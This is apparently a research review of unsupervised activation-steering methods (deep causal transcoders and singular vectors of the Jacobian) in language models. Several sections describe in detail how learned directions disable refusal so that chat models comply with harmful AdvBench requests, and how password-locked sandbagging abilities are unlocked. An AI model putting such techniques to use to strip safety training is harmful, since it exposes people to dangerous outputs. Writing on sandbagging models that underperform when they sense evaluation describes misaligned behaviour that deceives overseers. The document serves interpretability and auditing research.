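The cause is unclear. The safety training may have made the slice unusually sensitive on harmful prompts, so even short random pushes changed the scrambled activations nonlinearly. The source layer also differed from the usual layer 10. Mack's impression is that Mistral-7B is generally more sensitive to the choice of $R$ than Qwen-1.5-7B.

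Another possibility is that $E(R)$ measures the wrong thing. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes regions of the residual stream within which a model's output hardly changes. These regions appear to be much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly linear, and the boundaries of the linear regions don't correspond to differences in meaning. A push could therefore make the slice measurably nonlinear long before it changes what the model writes.

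### How narrow the useful range is

The best data on the useful range come from the small Llama replication. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* applied Mack's older April 2024 method, which also needs a value of $R$, to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The source and target layers were about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model, and the training prompt was "How can I make a bomb?"

Some of the 128 vectors had clear effects. One made the model answer requests it normally refused, although the model often just listed implausible meanings of the request. Subtracting the same vector made the model refuse to write a haiku about flowers. Other vectors switched its answers to German, Vietnamese or Chinese, and two made it respond to ordinary questions as if it were a crisis helpline.

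The two authors, who describe themselves as new to the field, then varied $R$ and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the completions were comprehensible. Coherence began to fall above 0.55, and beyond about 0.9 most completions were nonsense. They judged the behaviour most interesting at around 0.7, so a value 30% too large would have made most completions nonsense. An error as large as the one on Mistral would put $R$ completely outside this range, though the range may be wider in larger models.

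They also propose choosing $R$ automatically, by finding the peak of a "diversity score" computed from the completions of different vectors. The peak came at 0.7 or 0.75 (the write-up gives both), close to their subjective choice. But they define the score as the mean cosine similarity between completions, which is higher when the completions are more alike. Under that definition, the score should be close to its maximum at very small $R$, where every vector leaves the answer unchanged, yet the reported curve falls on both sides of its peak. The curve looks more like a measure of difference, so anyone copying the method would need to check whether the code computes similarity or difference.

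### What random directions can say about learned ones

Calibration uses random directions but steering uses learned ones, and the network can respond very differently to the two at the same length. In the earlier example of a single exponential unit in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical dot product of 1/64 with the unit's input direction. A random vector therefore has to be about 64 times longer than one along the input direction to produce the same gap, so calibrating with one such random vector would give $R \approx 64$ instead of 1.

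Adding more circuits reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 512 such circuits writing to perpendicular output directions, each random push triggers all of them slightly, and the expected squared gap for one push reaches 0.5 at $R \approx 12$. A push of that length along any one of the input directions would give a response of about 160,000. So if a slice's curvature came only from separate circuits of this kind, calibration would badly overestimate $R$. On Mistral, calibration underestimated $R$, which suggests that much of the response to random pushes came from another source of curvature spread over many directions.

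In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the residual stream of GPT2-small in different kinds of direction and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They made the changes near the start of the network, at the last token of ten-token texts. When they rotated a real activation towards a random one, keeping its length fixed, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moved the activation by 68% of its length. When they started from artificial activations drawn at random, the output started changing immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation a plateau.

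They explain plateaus by error correction, the same filtering of interference that Mack's argument relies on. A random push spreads over many features, so it must be longer than a push concentrated on a few features before it crosses any feature's threshold. If so, lengths measured with random directions should overestimate the length that learned directions need.

Their results support this only in part. Directions drawn uniformly at random, as in Mack's calibration, had much less effect than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Directions towards other real activations seemed to have even more effect, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that comparison. Lee (2024) explains that the directions in these experiments came from subtracting the original activation, which distorted the baseline. Using a better baseline, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found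 in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that SAE directions could have either more or less effect than random ones, depending on the type of SAE and how many entries it used at a time. We therefore can't predict how large a push a direction needs just from knowing that it came from a feature-finding method.

#### Plateaus and the depth of the slice

Plateaus also give a reason to expect $\lambda$ to depend on the number of layers. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) studied them in GPT-2 Large by moving gradually from one text's activation to another's, for pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The output changed steadily for some pairs, but for others it hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again.

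The jump became sharper with more layers between the intervention and the measurement, and early layers sharpened it more than late ones. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were largest at the jump, and their effects roughly multiplied from layer to layer.

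In a deep slice with a sharp jump, $E(R)$ would stay low and then rise steeply at the edge of the plateau. A wide range of $\lambda$ values would then give nearly the same $R$ for that direction. But other directions could reach their edges at different lengths, and summing over random directions hides this variation.

There may be no second plateau after the jump, either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around activations built from SAE features. A steered activation is also artificial. If it also lacks a plateau, small further increases in length could keep changing the output, which would fit the narrow range in the Llama experiment.

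### Curvature differs from one direction to another

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly models respond to changes in a steering vector. Their Hessian is a matrix, unlike the Hessian tensor of a slice, because it contains the second derivatives of a single number. That number is the negative log-probability of a first token that signals the desired behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". They averaged this loss over 12 prompts and computed its Hessian at an existing steering vector from contrastive activation addition (CAA), rather than at zero.

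They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four behaviours, at three layers each. Across these 36 conditions, the largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest in absolute value. The second-order change in the loss is proportional to the eigenvalue times the squared length of the push, so pushes along the two directions must differ in length by a factor of about 7 to 61 to produce second-order changes of equal size. A single $R$ can't suit directions that differ this much. However, these ratios compare only the extremes, and the estimate of the smallest eigenvalue depends on the number of iterations. In one condition, going from 20 to 80 iterations raised the ratio from 766 to 1,488. Directions from a DCT probably vary less, since the training selects all of them for large effects.

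Azizi and colleagues conclude that the sharpest directions, those with the most curvature, work against steering. They projected the CAA vector onto the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled the result, and tried ten strengths from 0.25 to 5. The model then favoured the opposite behaviour on 53–100% of inputs. In their control with random directions, it did so on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, so the lower rates for sharp directions are unremarkable. The score also compares the probabilities of the desired and opposite tokens without subtracting the unsteered model's values, so even a vector with no effect could appear to reverse the behaviour.

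The tests on longer text are more convincing. Removing the 15 sharpest directions from the CAA vector typically shortened it by less than 3% but improved the results in all 25 conditions. In one test on Mistral, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. These comparisons each used only one strength per behaviour, either 3 or 5, so a shorter CAA vector might have achieved some of the same improvement. Strength did matter in a separate test on Qwen, which used harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. At strength 1, the CAA vector raised false refusals from 4% to 16%, while the cleaned vector raised them to 11%. At strength 2, the model fully refused 53% of the questions with the CAA vector and 6% with the cleaned one.

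These findings seem to conflict with the aim of a DCT, which is meant to find directions with large downstream effects. A difference in averaging may explain this. The main term in the curvature matrix averages squared responses over prompts, so a direction whose effect changes sign from prompt to prompt still counts as sharp. A DCT averages the changes themselves, so such effects cancel. Measuring the curvature along learned DCT directions would test this explanation.

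If directions differ this much, it makes sense to choose a separate steering length for each one after training. Testing eight lengths for each of 512 learned directions takes 4,096 forward passes through the slice, fewer than the 5,120 in a ten-round training run. Plotting each direction's response against length would show where the response stops being linear, and reading a few completions at nearby lengths would show whether the model still writes sensibly. The Llama replication used a simpler method, scaling each chosen vector by hand until its behaviour appeared.

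## Scoring the directions: do they generalise, and is the extra machinery needed?

Reading a few completions is a good way to check one direction, but an OGI run produces 512. For his main comparison, Mack used a score that takes only one forward pass per request. When a chat model gets a harmful request, the first word of its answer usually shows whether it will comply. He therefore compared the model's logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) for "Sure" and "Sorry" at that position. The compliance score of a direction $v$ is the average difference over a set of requests, with $Rv$ added at the source layer:

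$$C(v) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\big[\,\text{logit}_p(\text{Sure}) - \text{logit}_p(\text{Sorry})\,\big]$$

A difference of 8 makes "Sure" about 3,000 times as likely as "Sorry", while a difference of $-6$ makes "Sorry" about 400 times as likely as "Sure".

### The comparison on Qwen

Mack shuffled the 521 AdvBench requests ten times. For each shuffle, he trained DCTs on the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 requests and picked the direction with the highest compliance score on the first 32, which include the training requests. He then scored that direction on the last 100, which he had not used for training or selection.

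Each DCT supplied 512 candidate directions. The linear and quadratic DCTs do not determine the signs of their input directions, so for these he learned 256 directions and added their negatives. All the DCTs used layers 10 to 20 of Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat and the same calibrated length.

According to the text description of Mack's graph, the exponential, quadratic and projected linear DCTs all scored around 8, whatever the number of training requests, and the linear DCT from the full Jacobian scored around $-6$. Mack reports that the exponential DCT scored highest at every training size and that the quadratic DCT beat both linear versions. He concludes that directions that aren't perpendicular generalise better.

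These values may be imprecise. In one exponential run trained on eight requests, the best direction scored 14.19 on the test requests. If Mack picked that direction by its test score, the number is somewhat inflated, but it is still well above 8. Either the results vary a lot between shuffles or the description of the graph is only approximate.

#### The odd result for the full Jacobian

A score of $-6$ means that even the best of 512 candidates left the model strongly inclined to refuse. Mack attributes this to the perpendicularity constraint, but the input directions of the projected version are perpendicular too. The shared length $R$ could have been too short for the exact singular vectors, but it is unclear why the same length would suit the projected ones.

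A programming error is another possibility. If the code for the experiment swapped the input and output directions, as Mack's pseudocode for the full Jacobian does, it added layer-20 directions at layer 10, and the score is weak evidence about the Jacobian. The code is public, so anyone can check this. Later work gives some reason to suspect an error, since *Power Steering* reports that the leading singular vectors from several source layers switched off refusal in Qwen3-8B.

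#### The small gap between the other three

Even if the $-6$ is correct, the projected linear DCT comes close to the exponential one while using only first derivatives and far less computation.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the number of useful candidates. The projected Jacobian gives only 32 meaningful directions, or 64 candidates counting both signs. If the scores of meaningful candidates followed a normal distribution, the best of 64 would typically be 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 512 about 3.0. An exponential DCT could therefore have a higher best score even if its directions were no better on average.

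The task may also be too easy to show a difference between the methods. In the exponential run with the 14.19, 240 of the 512 directions scored above 5. Since nearly half of that method's directions work, it isn't surprising that another method also finds one.

For a single behaviour that the prompts are likely to bring out, Mack similarly recommends trying the projected linear DCT first and moving to an exponential one if necessary. He prefers exponential DCTs for listing as many behaviours as possible. He has the impression that the projected version misses many of the stranger directions, such as the music-theory one, but he hasn't measured this.

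### What the compliance score misses

The score compares the probabilities of only two words at one position. A vector that makes "Sorry" less likely raises the score even if the model then refuses in other words, and the score could be high even when both words are very unlikely, because it depends on their ratio. Averaging over requests can also hide failures, since a score of 8 could come from 20 on half the requests and $-4$ on the other half.

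Mack did not measure fluency, but he found the completions for the top directions fluent at his calibrated length. In a separate experiment on a model with stronger safety training, he used a classifier to judge whole answers. The direction with the highest compliance score overcame that training on most test requests.

The score ignores side effects, which is a more serious problem for judging whether higher derivatives help. In the toy slice with refusal and French, with $c = 0.5$, a push of length 3 along the leading singular vector of the Jacobian gives a response of 12.4 in both output directions. A push of length 2.6 along the true refusal feature gives the same 12.4 for refusal but only 2.7 for French. A score that measured only refusal would rate the two pushes equally. Separating such features is the main theoretical advantage of higher derivatives, so Mack's comparison may underestimate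 their value.

### Recovering a locked ability

Mack also tested whether a learned direction could bring back an ability that training had hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained DeepSeek-Math-7B to imitate the answers of a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems was 65% with the password and 3% without it.

Mack trained an exponential DCT on eight problems without using the password, keeping the settings from the Qwen experiment. He picked the direction with the highest accuracy on 32 validation problems and tested it on 100 others. Accuracy rose to 23%, which closes about a third of the gap:

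$$\frac{23 - 3}{65 - 3} = \frac{20}{62} \approx 32\%.$$

With only 100 test problems, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 16% to 32%, which corresponds to closing between a fifth and a half of the gap. Even the low end is well above 3%, so the direction clearly raised accuracy.

Learning the directions required no answers, but choosing among them required the answers to 32 problems, so the result is only partly unsupervised. The separate test set was essential because the best of many directions can score well on the validation problems by chance. If all 512 directions were useless and each answer had an independent 3% chance of being right, the best-scoring direction would typically still get 5 of the 32 validation problems right, an apparent accuracy of 16%.

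Someone with 32 answered problems has other options. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on demonstrations was already known to restore abilities locked behind a password. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) A response prefill is even simpler. The tester writes the opening words of the answer and lets the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses prefills because they recover part of the hidden ability without training or demonstrations. Mack doesn't report comparing a DCT with either method, so we don't know whether it recovers more ability from the same information.

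Some newer methods solve an easier problem. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests password-locked models using internal activations recorded with the password present. An auditor who had the password could just type it in, so Mack's version of the test is closer to a real audit.

*A Causal Model* also offers some support for Mack's picture of shallow circuits. It proposes that early layers of a sandbagging model write a signal to underperform along one axis of the residual stream, and that a later layer reads this axis before the model answers. Interventions based on this idea recovered the locked abilities in the cases where the theory predicted they could. The proposed mechanism closely resembles the two-step circuit that Mack suggests for passwords. If his locked model works the same way, a better choice of layers or length might recover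 much more than a third of the gap, since he tuned neither for this model.

### How far first derivatives go

The best evidence that first derivatives may be enough comes from a direct comparison that Ayyub and Strand presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested singular vectors of the Jacobian, Mack's April 2024 method, and contrastive activation addition (CAA) on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions that Anthropic had written about advanced AI risks. They measured the difference in logits between the possible answers at the first token, and also had another language model judge answers sampled in full.

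Mack's older method and the singular vectors both steered more strongly than CAA, and their effects carried over better from one set of questions to another. The singular vectors came very close to Mack's method on the logit measure, though Mack's method had a modest advantage on sampled answers. The singular vectors took far less computation per pair of layers.

#### How they chose the vectors

*Power Steering* gives more detail about an experiment on two of these sets, one about whether the model accepts correction by humans and the other about whether it resists being shut down. The singular-vector method and Mack's method each produced 12 vectors from a single prompt, using layer 7 as the source and layer 32 as the target. CAA produced one vector at layer 22 from 150 prompts. The test used 60 questions from each set, with pushes of up to 25 in either direction.

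The comparison with CAA isn't entirely fair. *Power Steering* chose the best of 12 vectors by looking at the logits on the evaluation questions, while CAA had only one vector to offer. With CAA, though, the model gave a clear answer at every strength, whereas strong pushes with the other vectors often left the answer unclear. The comparison between singular vectors and Mack's method is fairer, since both had 12 candidates and the same selection procedure.

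The methods moved the typical answer, but none worked on every question, and a substantial share of questions stayed on the wrong side. Computing singular vectors from 32 prompts instead of one did not noticeably help.

The selected singular vector was number 9 of the 12. *Power Steering* notes that the singular values are nearly tied after about the first five, which makes the individual vectors noisy. A useful vector can therefore appear where the SVD's choice of directions is close to arbitrary. Ranking by singular value would have missed this one, so the candidates still have to be scored by their effect on the model.

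#### Arithmetic in a base model

A second experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training. Given problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", it copied the format of earlier examples and guessed, getting about 6% right. Mack's April 2024 method had found a vector that made an older base model reason step by step, and *Power Steering* tried to do the same with singular vectors from all 378 pairs of layers. The best one raised accuracy to 90%. Further tests used this vector and one other:

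| Vector added | Like the training prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| From layers 7 and 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| From layers 9 and 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The vectors generalised well to related problems but made the model worse at hard word problems, perhaps because the vectors' length suited the original format. They probably didn't teach the model any arithmetic, since it already got 97.5% of direct multiplications right without steering. Its difficulty was with the format. As with the locked model, choosing the vectors relied on knowing the right answers, this time with up to 4,536 candidates (12 for each pair of layers).

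#### What this means for higher derivatives

These results weaken the claim that a search needs higher derivatives to find useful directions. They don't settle whether an exponential DCT finds more of them, because the comparison used the older nonlinear method, which should handle overlapping directions less well than OGI.

The questions also favour any method that finds strong directions. *Power Steering* had most success with what it calls decision forks, prompts on which the model is already close to giving either of two responses. On stories and code, the vectors mostly changed formatting and style. One low-ranked vector did sometimes make Qwen3-8B refuse a harmless role-play request. *Power Steering* suggests that first derivatives may only amplify behaviour the network is already sensitive to, and that nonlinear searches may find less predictable behaviour. Nobody has yet shown this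 by counting the behaviours each method finds.

### An outside test of DCTs

*Beyond Linear Steering* uses DCTs as a baseline for its method, K-Steering. K-Steering trains a small classifier to recognise labelled behaviours from a model's activations, then moves the activations along the classifier's gradient. In the tests, models had to adopt conversational tones, such as casual or cautious, and debating styles, such as arguing by analogy.

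For the DCT baseline, the researchers learned 256 vectors and matched each target behaviour to the vector that most increased its probability, as measured by a classifier on the final layer. The table gives the average increase in that probability when they steered towards one behaviour at a time.

| Task and model | CAA | DCT | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
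| Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tones, Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Debating styles, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Debating styles, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

DCTs matched or beat CAA in four of the five cases, which is respectable given that CAA learned from 100 labelled pairs and the DCT used labels only to choose among finished vectors. But DCTs came last on each of four other, more conventional targets. They scored 0.04 on bias, compared with 0.36 for CAA, and 0.11 on refusal, compared with 0.37. DCTs also did worse than CAA at removing 15 of 16 tones and styles from Llama-3.2-3B.

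The setup probably put DCTs at a disadvantage. The researchers trained them on the last five layers of each model, whereas Mack used ten layers starting about a third of the way through. By the last five layers, most of the content of a model's output may already be determined. The low score for refusal fits this explanation, because refusal was the behaviour Mack found most easily with DCTs in earlier layers. The final-layer classifier is also an imperfect measure. The researchers had a language model compare K-Steering with CAA in 15 cases where the classifier's scores differed most, and its choice of winner matched the classifier's in only 10.

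### What a better test would look like

A fair comparison would give every method the same prompts, the same number of candidate vectors and the same labelled examples for choosing among them. It should also test random vectors of the same length in the same way, by picking the best of 512 on the validation prompts and then testing it on new ones. Mack's comparison has no random-vector baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the score comes from trying many vectors.

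CAA alone is a weak baseline. Azizi and colleagues report that, by their measure, the CAA vector pointed the wrong way at most layers on three of their four tasks. They also cite earlier work in which CAA moved behaviour in the wrong direction on 30–50% of inputs. A stronger baseline would be a vector optimised for the target behaviour on one or a few examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors trained on a single example can generalise to many other inputs. Generalising from eight prompts is therefore not by itself evidence for tensor methods.

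Each vector also needs its own length, chosen without the test prompts. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, a language model rates the coherence of 20 completions at each length, and a binary search finds the greatest length at which no more than one completion falls below a threshold. This procedure would still allow a vector that keeps the text fluent but damages the model's abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore looks for the largest change in behaviour that stays within set limits on lost capability. It also uses separate data to build the vectors and expresses their length relative to the typical size of the residual stream, so that lengths can be compared across layers and models.

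Side effects can be measured by adjusting each vector's length until all the methods have the same effect on the target behaviour, then comparing everything else that changed. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for verb forms. It adjusts each method until the model gives the same share of probability to forms like "runs" as opposed to "run". It then rescales the probabilities of all the unrelated words to add up to 1 and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far this distribution has moved. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the paper's own method moved the distribution less than each rival did at early and middle layers, by median factors of 1.8 to 3.6. This method uses only first derivatives, but it starts from a known target. Applying the same test to a DCT would show whether higher derivatives give directions with fewer side effects when there is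 no label.

Each method should be run with several random seeds, because OGI's starting directions depend on a random projection, and with several sets of training prompts. Results for individual prompts matter too, since an average can hide the fact that a vector works on half of them and has the opposite effect on the rest.

Refusal shouldn't be the only target, since it seems to be one of the easiest behaviours to find. Models with deliberately hidden behaviours would provide a harder test with a known answer. *Reference-Grafting* uses several kinds, including a model trained with reinforcement learning to underperform whenever a cue suggests it is being evaluated, with no password to discover. One team could plant ten different behaviours in a model, and another could search it without knowing what they are. Each method would get the same computing budget, and people would read the same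 number of completions from each. Mack's method is meant to find many directions at once, so the number of planted behaviours people recognised would be a much more direct measure of its success than the score of its single best vector.

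## Handling redundancy: many directions, one behaviour

Many of the directions found in a single OGI run can produce the same behaviour. In one of Mack's exponential runs, 240 of the 512 input directions, nearly half, had a compliance score above 5. The threshold was arbitrary, but he reports that each of the 240 appeared to make the model comply. Either the model has hundreds of separate "this request is harmless" directions, or the method keeps finding imperfect copies of a few.

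### How similar the 240 vectors are

The absolute dot product between two of these vectors averages 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For random unit vectors of the same dimension, the average would be about 0.012. Mack also computed the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) of the matrix whose columns are the 240 vectors. It was about 38, and he concludes that the vectors don't lie close to a much smaller subspace.

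We can use the condition number to estimate how long a part of each vector no combination of the other 239 can produce, though Mack doesn't do this calculation. If all the dot products are positive, their average and spread put the largest singular value between 9.3 and 9.9. Dividing by the condition number gives a smallest singular value of about 0.25, so that part of each vector is at least about 0.25 long.

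Linear independence is weak evidence for separate features, because 240 copies of one direction, each with its own random noise, would also be linearly independent in 4,096 dimensions. Mack gives no similarity figures for the 272 vectors that scored below 5. If those overlap with one another as much, the 0.36 similarity may reflect something common to the whole run and have little to do with harmfulness.

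### Adding and ablating averages

If the vectors were noisy copies of one direction, averaging them should cancel the noise and give a better vector. Mack tried two kinds of average: the mean of the 240 vectors and the leading singular vector of their matrix. The table gives compliance scores on test requests.

| Intervention | Individual vectors, average | Best individual vector | Mean vector | Leading singular vector |
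|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding input directions | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Ablating input directions | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |
| Ablating output directions | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 | 2.90 |

When Mack added vectors, both averages beat the typical individual vector but fell well short of the best one. He takes this as evidence that the vectors are not noisy copies of a single direction. When he ablated vectors, both averages beat even the best individual vector.

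The comparison with 14.19 is a little unfair, because the largest of 240 measured scores is biased upward, while the mean vector's 9.80 is a single measurement. The bias is probably small. Even if the logit difference varied by 10 between requests, an average over 100 requests would have a standard error of 1. Given how widely the vectors' scores vary, the highest score would then be too high by roughly 0.7, compared with a gap of 4.4. For ablation, the bias favours the individual vectors, and they still did worse.

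The ablation results resemble an earlier finding. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average internal vector on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Ablating the resulting direction at every layer and token position made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, which seems hard to reconcile with 240 directions that each switch refusal off.

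To reconcile these findings, Mack proposes that the model has one primary "harmful" direction, which it uses on ordinary text, and many secondary directions that can also produce compliance when added. Removing the primary direction disables refusal, but removing a secondary one does little because the model wasn't using it.

### What a shared component would explain

A simpler picture accounts for part of this. The following check is not a published result. Suppose each vector is a mixture

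$$v_i = 0.6\,d + 0.8\,n_i,$$

where $d$ is a direction common to all of them and the $n_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $d$ and to one another. Any two of these vectors have a dot product of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, the average that Mack found. (He reports absolute values, so this again assumes that the dot products are positive.)

Suppose the model's signal for a harmful request lies along $d$ alone. Ablating one $v_i$ removes only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the signal, which may well leave enough for the model to refuse. In the mean of the 240 vectors, the $n_i$ nearly cancel, so after rescaling, the mean has a dot product of 0.996 with $d$, and ablating it removes 99% of the signal. Noisy copies of $d$ would therefore also give averages a large advantage under ablation, so secondary directions aren't needed to explain it.

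The results from adding vectors fit less well. At the same length, the mean vector pushes 1.66 times as far along $d$ as a typical individual vector does. If the score rose in proportion to that push, from an unsteered value of zero or below, the mean vector should score at least 13, but it scored 9.80. A general ceiling near 10 can't explain this, because one individual vector reached 14.19. One possible explanation is that a full-length push straight along $d$ goes too far. Steering with the mean vector at several lengths would test this.

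The spread of the dot products is also too wide for the simplest version, in which every vector has a component of exactly 0.6 along $d$ and the rest is random. The dot products would then vary by about 0.01, not 0.19. Both of Mack's figures can be reproduced if the shared component varies between vectors, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. Several families of vectors, with higher similarity within each family than between them, could also reproduce the figures. The published averages don't distinguish these cases.

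OGI itself might produce partial copies, if its updates only partly undo the orthogonalisation step.

A direct test would be to subtract the mean direction from each of the 240 vectors, rescale the remainder to length $R$, and add it to the model. If the remainders still cause compliance, secondary directions exist, but if they have no effect, one direction is enough. Mack doesn't report trying this.

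### Perpendicular vectors that all write code

Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Turner came close to such a test in 2024, before deep causal transcoding, using Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model of width 2,048. They started from a vector that Mack's April 2024 method had found, which made the model answer a question about building a bomb with Python code. They then searched for other vectors with the same effect:

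1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and record the residual stream at layer 16, averaged over token positions.
2. Start a new vector and use gradient descent to make it produce the same average at layer 16.
3. After every step, project the new vector so that it stays perpendicular to the original and to all those found earlier.
4. Repeat for the next vector.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths shrank towards zero. Nearly all of the vectors up to somewhere in the 800s made the model write code, mostly in Python. After about the 1,030th, most outputs were refusals or compliant answers in ordinary prose. For the first 700 or so vectors, the next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt stayed very close to those under the original vector.

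These vectors were also much longer than the original, with lengths of about 20 compared with 7. When Goldman-Wetzler shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. The search didn't limit length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist.

#### Could they all contain one true direction?

One commenter suggested that each vector might simply contain enough of a single "write code" direction $d$. Pythagoras' theorem limits how much. (This check isn't in the original post, although another commenter gave a looser bound of 0.05 by a similar argument.) If $v_1, \dots, v_{800}$ are perpendicular unit vectors, then for any unit vector $d$

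$$\sum_{i=1}^{800} (v_i \cdot d)^2 \le 1,$$

so the root-mean-square overlap is at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$. A random unit vector in 2,048 dimensions already has a typical overlap of 0.022. At length 20, a typical code vector pushes at most 0.7 along $d$, whereas the original pushed 7 if it pointed straight along $d$.

Random vectors of length 32 would also push about 0.7 along $d$, half of them with the right sign. If $d$ alone explained the behaviour, adding many of these random vectors should also make the model write code. This would be easy to test, but Goldman-Wetzler and Turner don't report doing so.

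A subspace with many dimensions could hold more vectors. A "code" subspace would need at least $800 \times 0.3^2 = 72$ dimensions for the 800 vectors to have a typical overlap of 0.3 with it. This limit doesn't apply to Mack's 240 vectors, whose average dot product is 0.36, so the two findings may have different causes.

The mean of the first $n$ code vectors makes the model write code if it is multiplied by $\sqrt n$ to restore its length. Goldman-Wetzler first tried the mean of the first 20 without rescaling it, and the model refused, which seemed to rule out a linear explanation. A commenter then pointed out that the mean of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of only $20/\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, which is too short to do anything. Rescaling worked less cleanly for the other behaviours Goldman-Wetzler tried. Rescaled means of vectors that had made the model write science problems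 sometimes made it comply with harmful requests instead.

#### Redundancy, adversarial vectors and tokens

Goldman-Wetzler offered two explanations and was confident in neither. A model might store a common concept along many directions so that it can use whichever one interferes least with the other concepts it represents. If so, common concepts should have more directions than rare ones. At first this seemed to hold, because copies of the code and compliance vectors matched the original's next-token probabilities better than copies of the vectors for two rarer behaviours, the science problems and answering as an alien species. But after reading more outputs, he concluded that the rarer behaviours also had about 800 working vectors each. Since the count barely depends on the concept, it probably reflects the model's width or the search procedure.

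The alternative explanation was that the vectors are adversarial, meaning that they exploit the network in a region its normal activations never reach. Their unusual length supports this, but Goldman-Wetzler took the fact that they also worked on other prompts as evidence against it. To help settle the question, he proposed having the model write a lot of code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors appear in its residual stream.

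Another commenter proposed that each vector stands for a different token common in code, such as "class", and that the model writes code because code leads to that token. This would explain why there are so many vectors for code, but there is no obvious set of 800 tokens that the alien-species vectors could stand for.

### Do different inputs lead to the same output?

A layer can respond in the same way to very different inputs, so perpendicular vectors at layer 8 may cause nearly the same change by layer 16. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner explicitly search for such vectors. A reader compared the residual streams at layer 16 and found them much more similar across different code vectors than across different random vectors.

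Vectors that nobody selected for having the same output give better evidence for a many-to-one map. In his April 2024 work on Qwen-14B-Chat, Mack found two perpendicular vectors that both made the model comply, and he measured the changes they caused at the target layer. The two changes had a cosine of 0.52 over all token positions taken together, and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the answer begins. The average over all pairs of vectors in that run, including those with unrelated effects, was 0.25, so some of the overlap isn't specific to compliance.

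The output directions from the DCT run don't show the same convergence. Their average absolute dot product was 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the matching input directions, and their condition number was 27, compared with 38. The difference from the April result may arise because a DCT's output direction describes the mean change over every position in the prompt, whereas the decision to comply probably depends most on the last position, where the April vectors agreed best. Measuring the changes the 240 vectors cause at that position would be a fairer test.

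Mack guesses that output directions at layer 20 are more abstract than shifts in the probabilities of particular tokens, but says he has no hard evidence for this.

### Multiple refusal directions in later work

The 240 vectors might also be finer variants of one concept. Mack describes their effects as slight variations on a theme, like repeated samples from a single uncensored model. The completions he prints differ in tone. The best vector produces serious numbered outlines, while the 240th produces a working script for one request and a cheerful magazine-style guide for another. Two examples are too few to show whether such differences are systematic, and he leaves the question for future work.

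Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for 11 categories of request, such as hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. They subtracted average activations, as Arditi and colleagues did. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

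Adding any of these directions made the model refuse more requests, whether or not it should. At the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma refused 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences between directions, but the researchers report much the same trade-off at lower strengths. Judged by refusal rates, the directions are variants of one behaviour, though the wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. The direction from questions about the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete questions made it give short, confused replies.

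Their ablation results look much like Mack's. The table gives the percentage of refused harmful prompts that the models stopped refusing.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (lowest to highest of 11) | 0.9–73.5 | 14.1–39.1 | 0.0–14.1 |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

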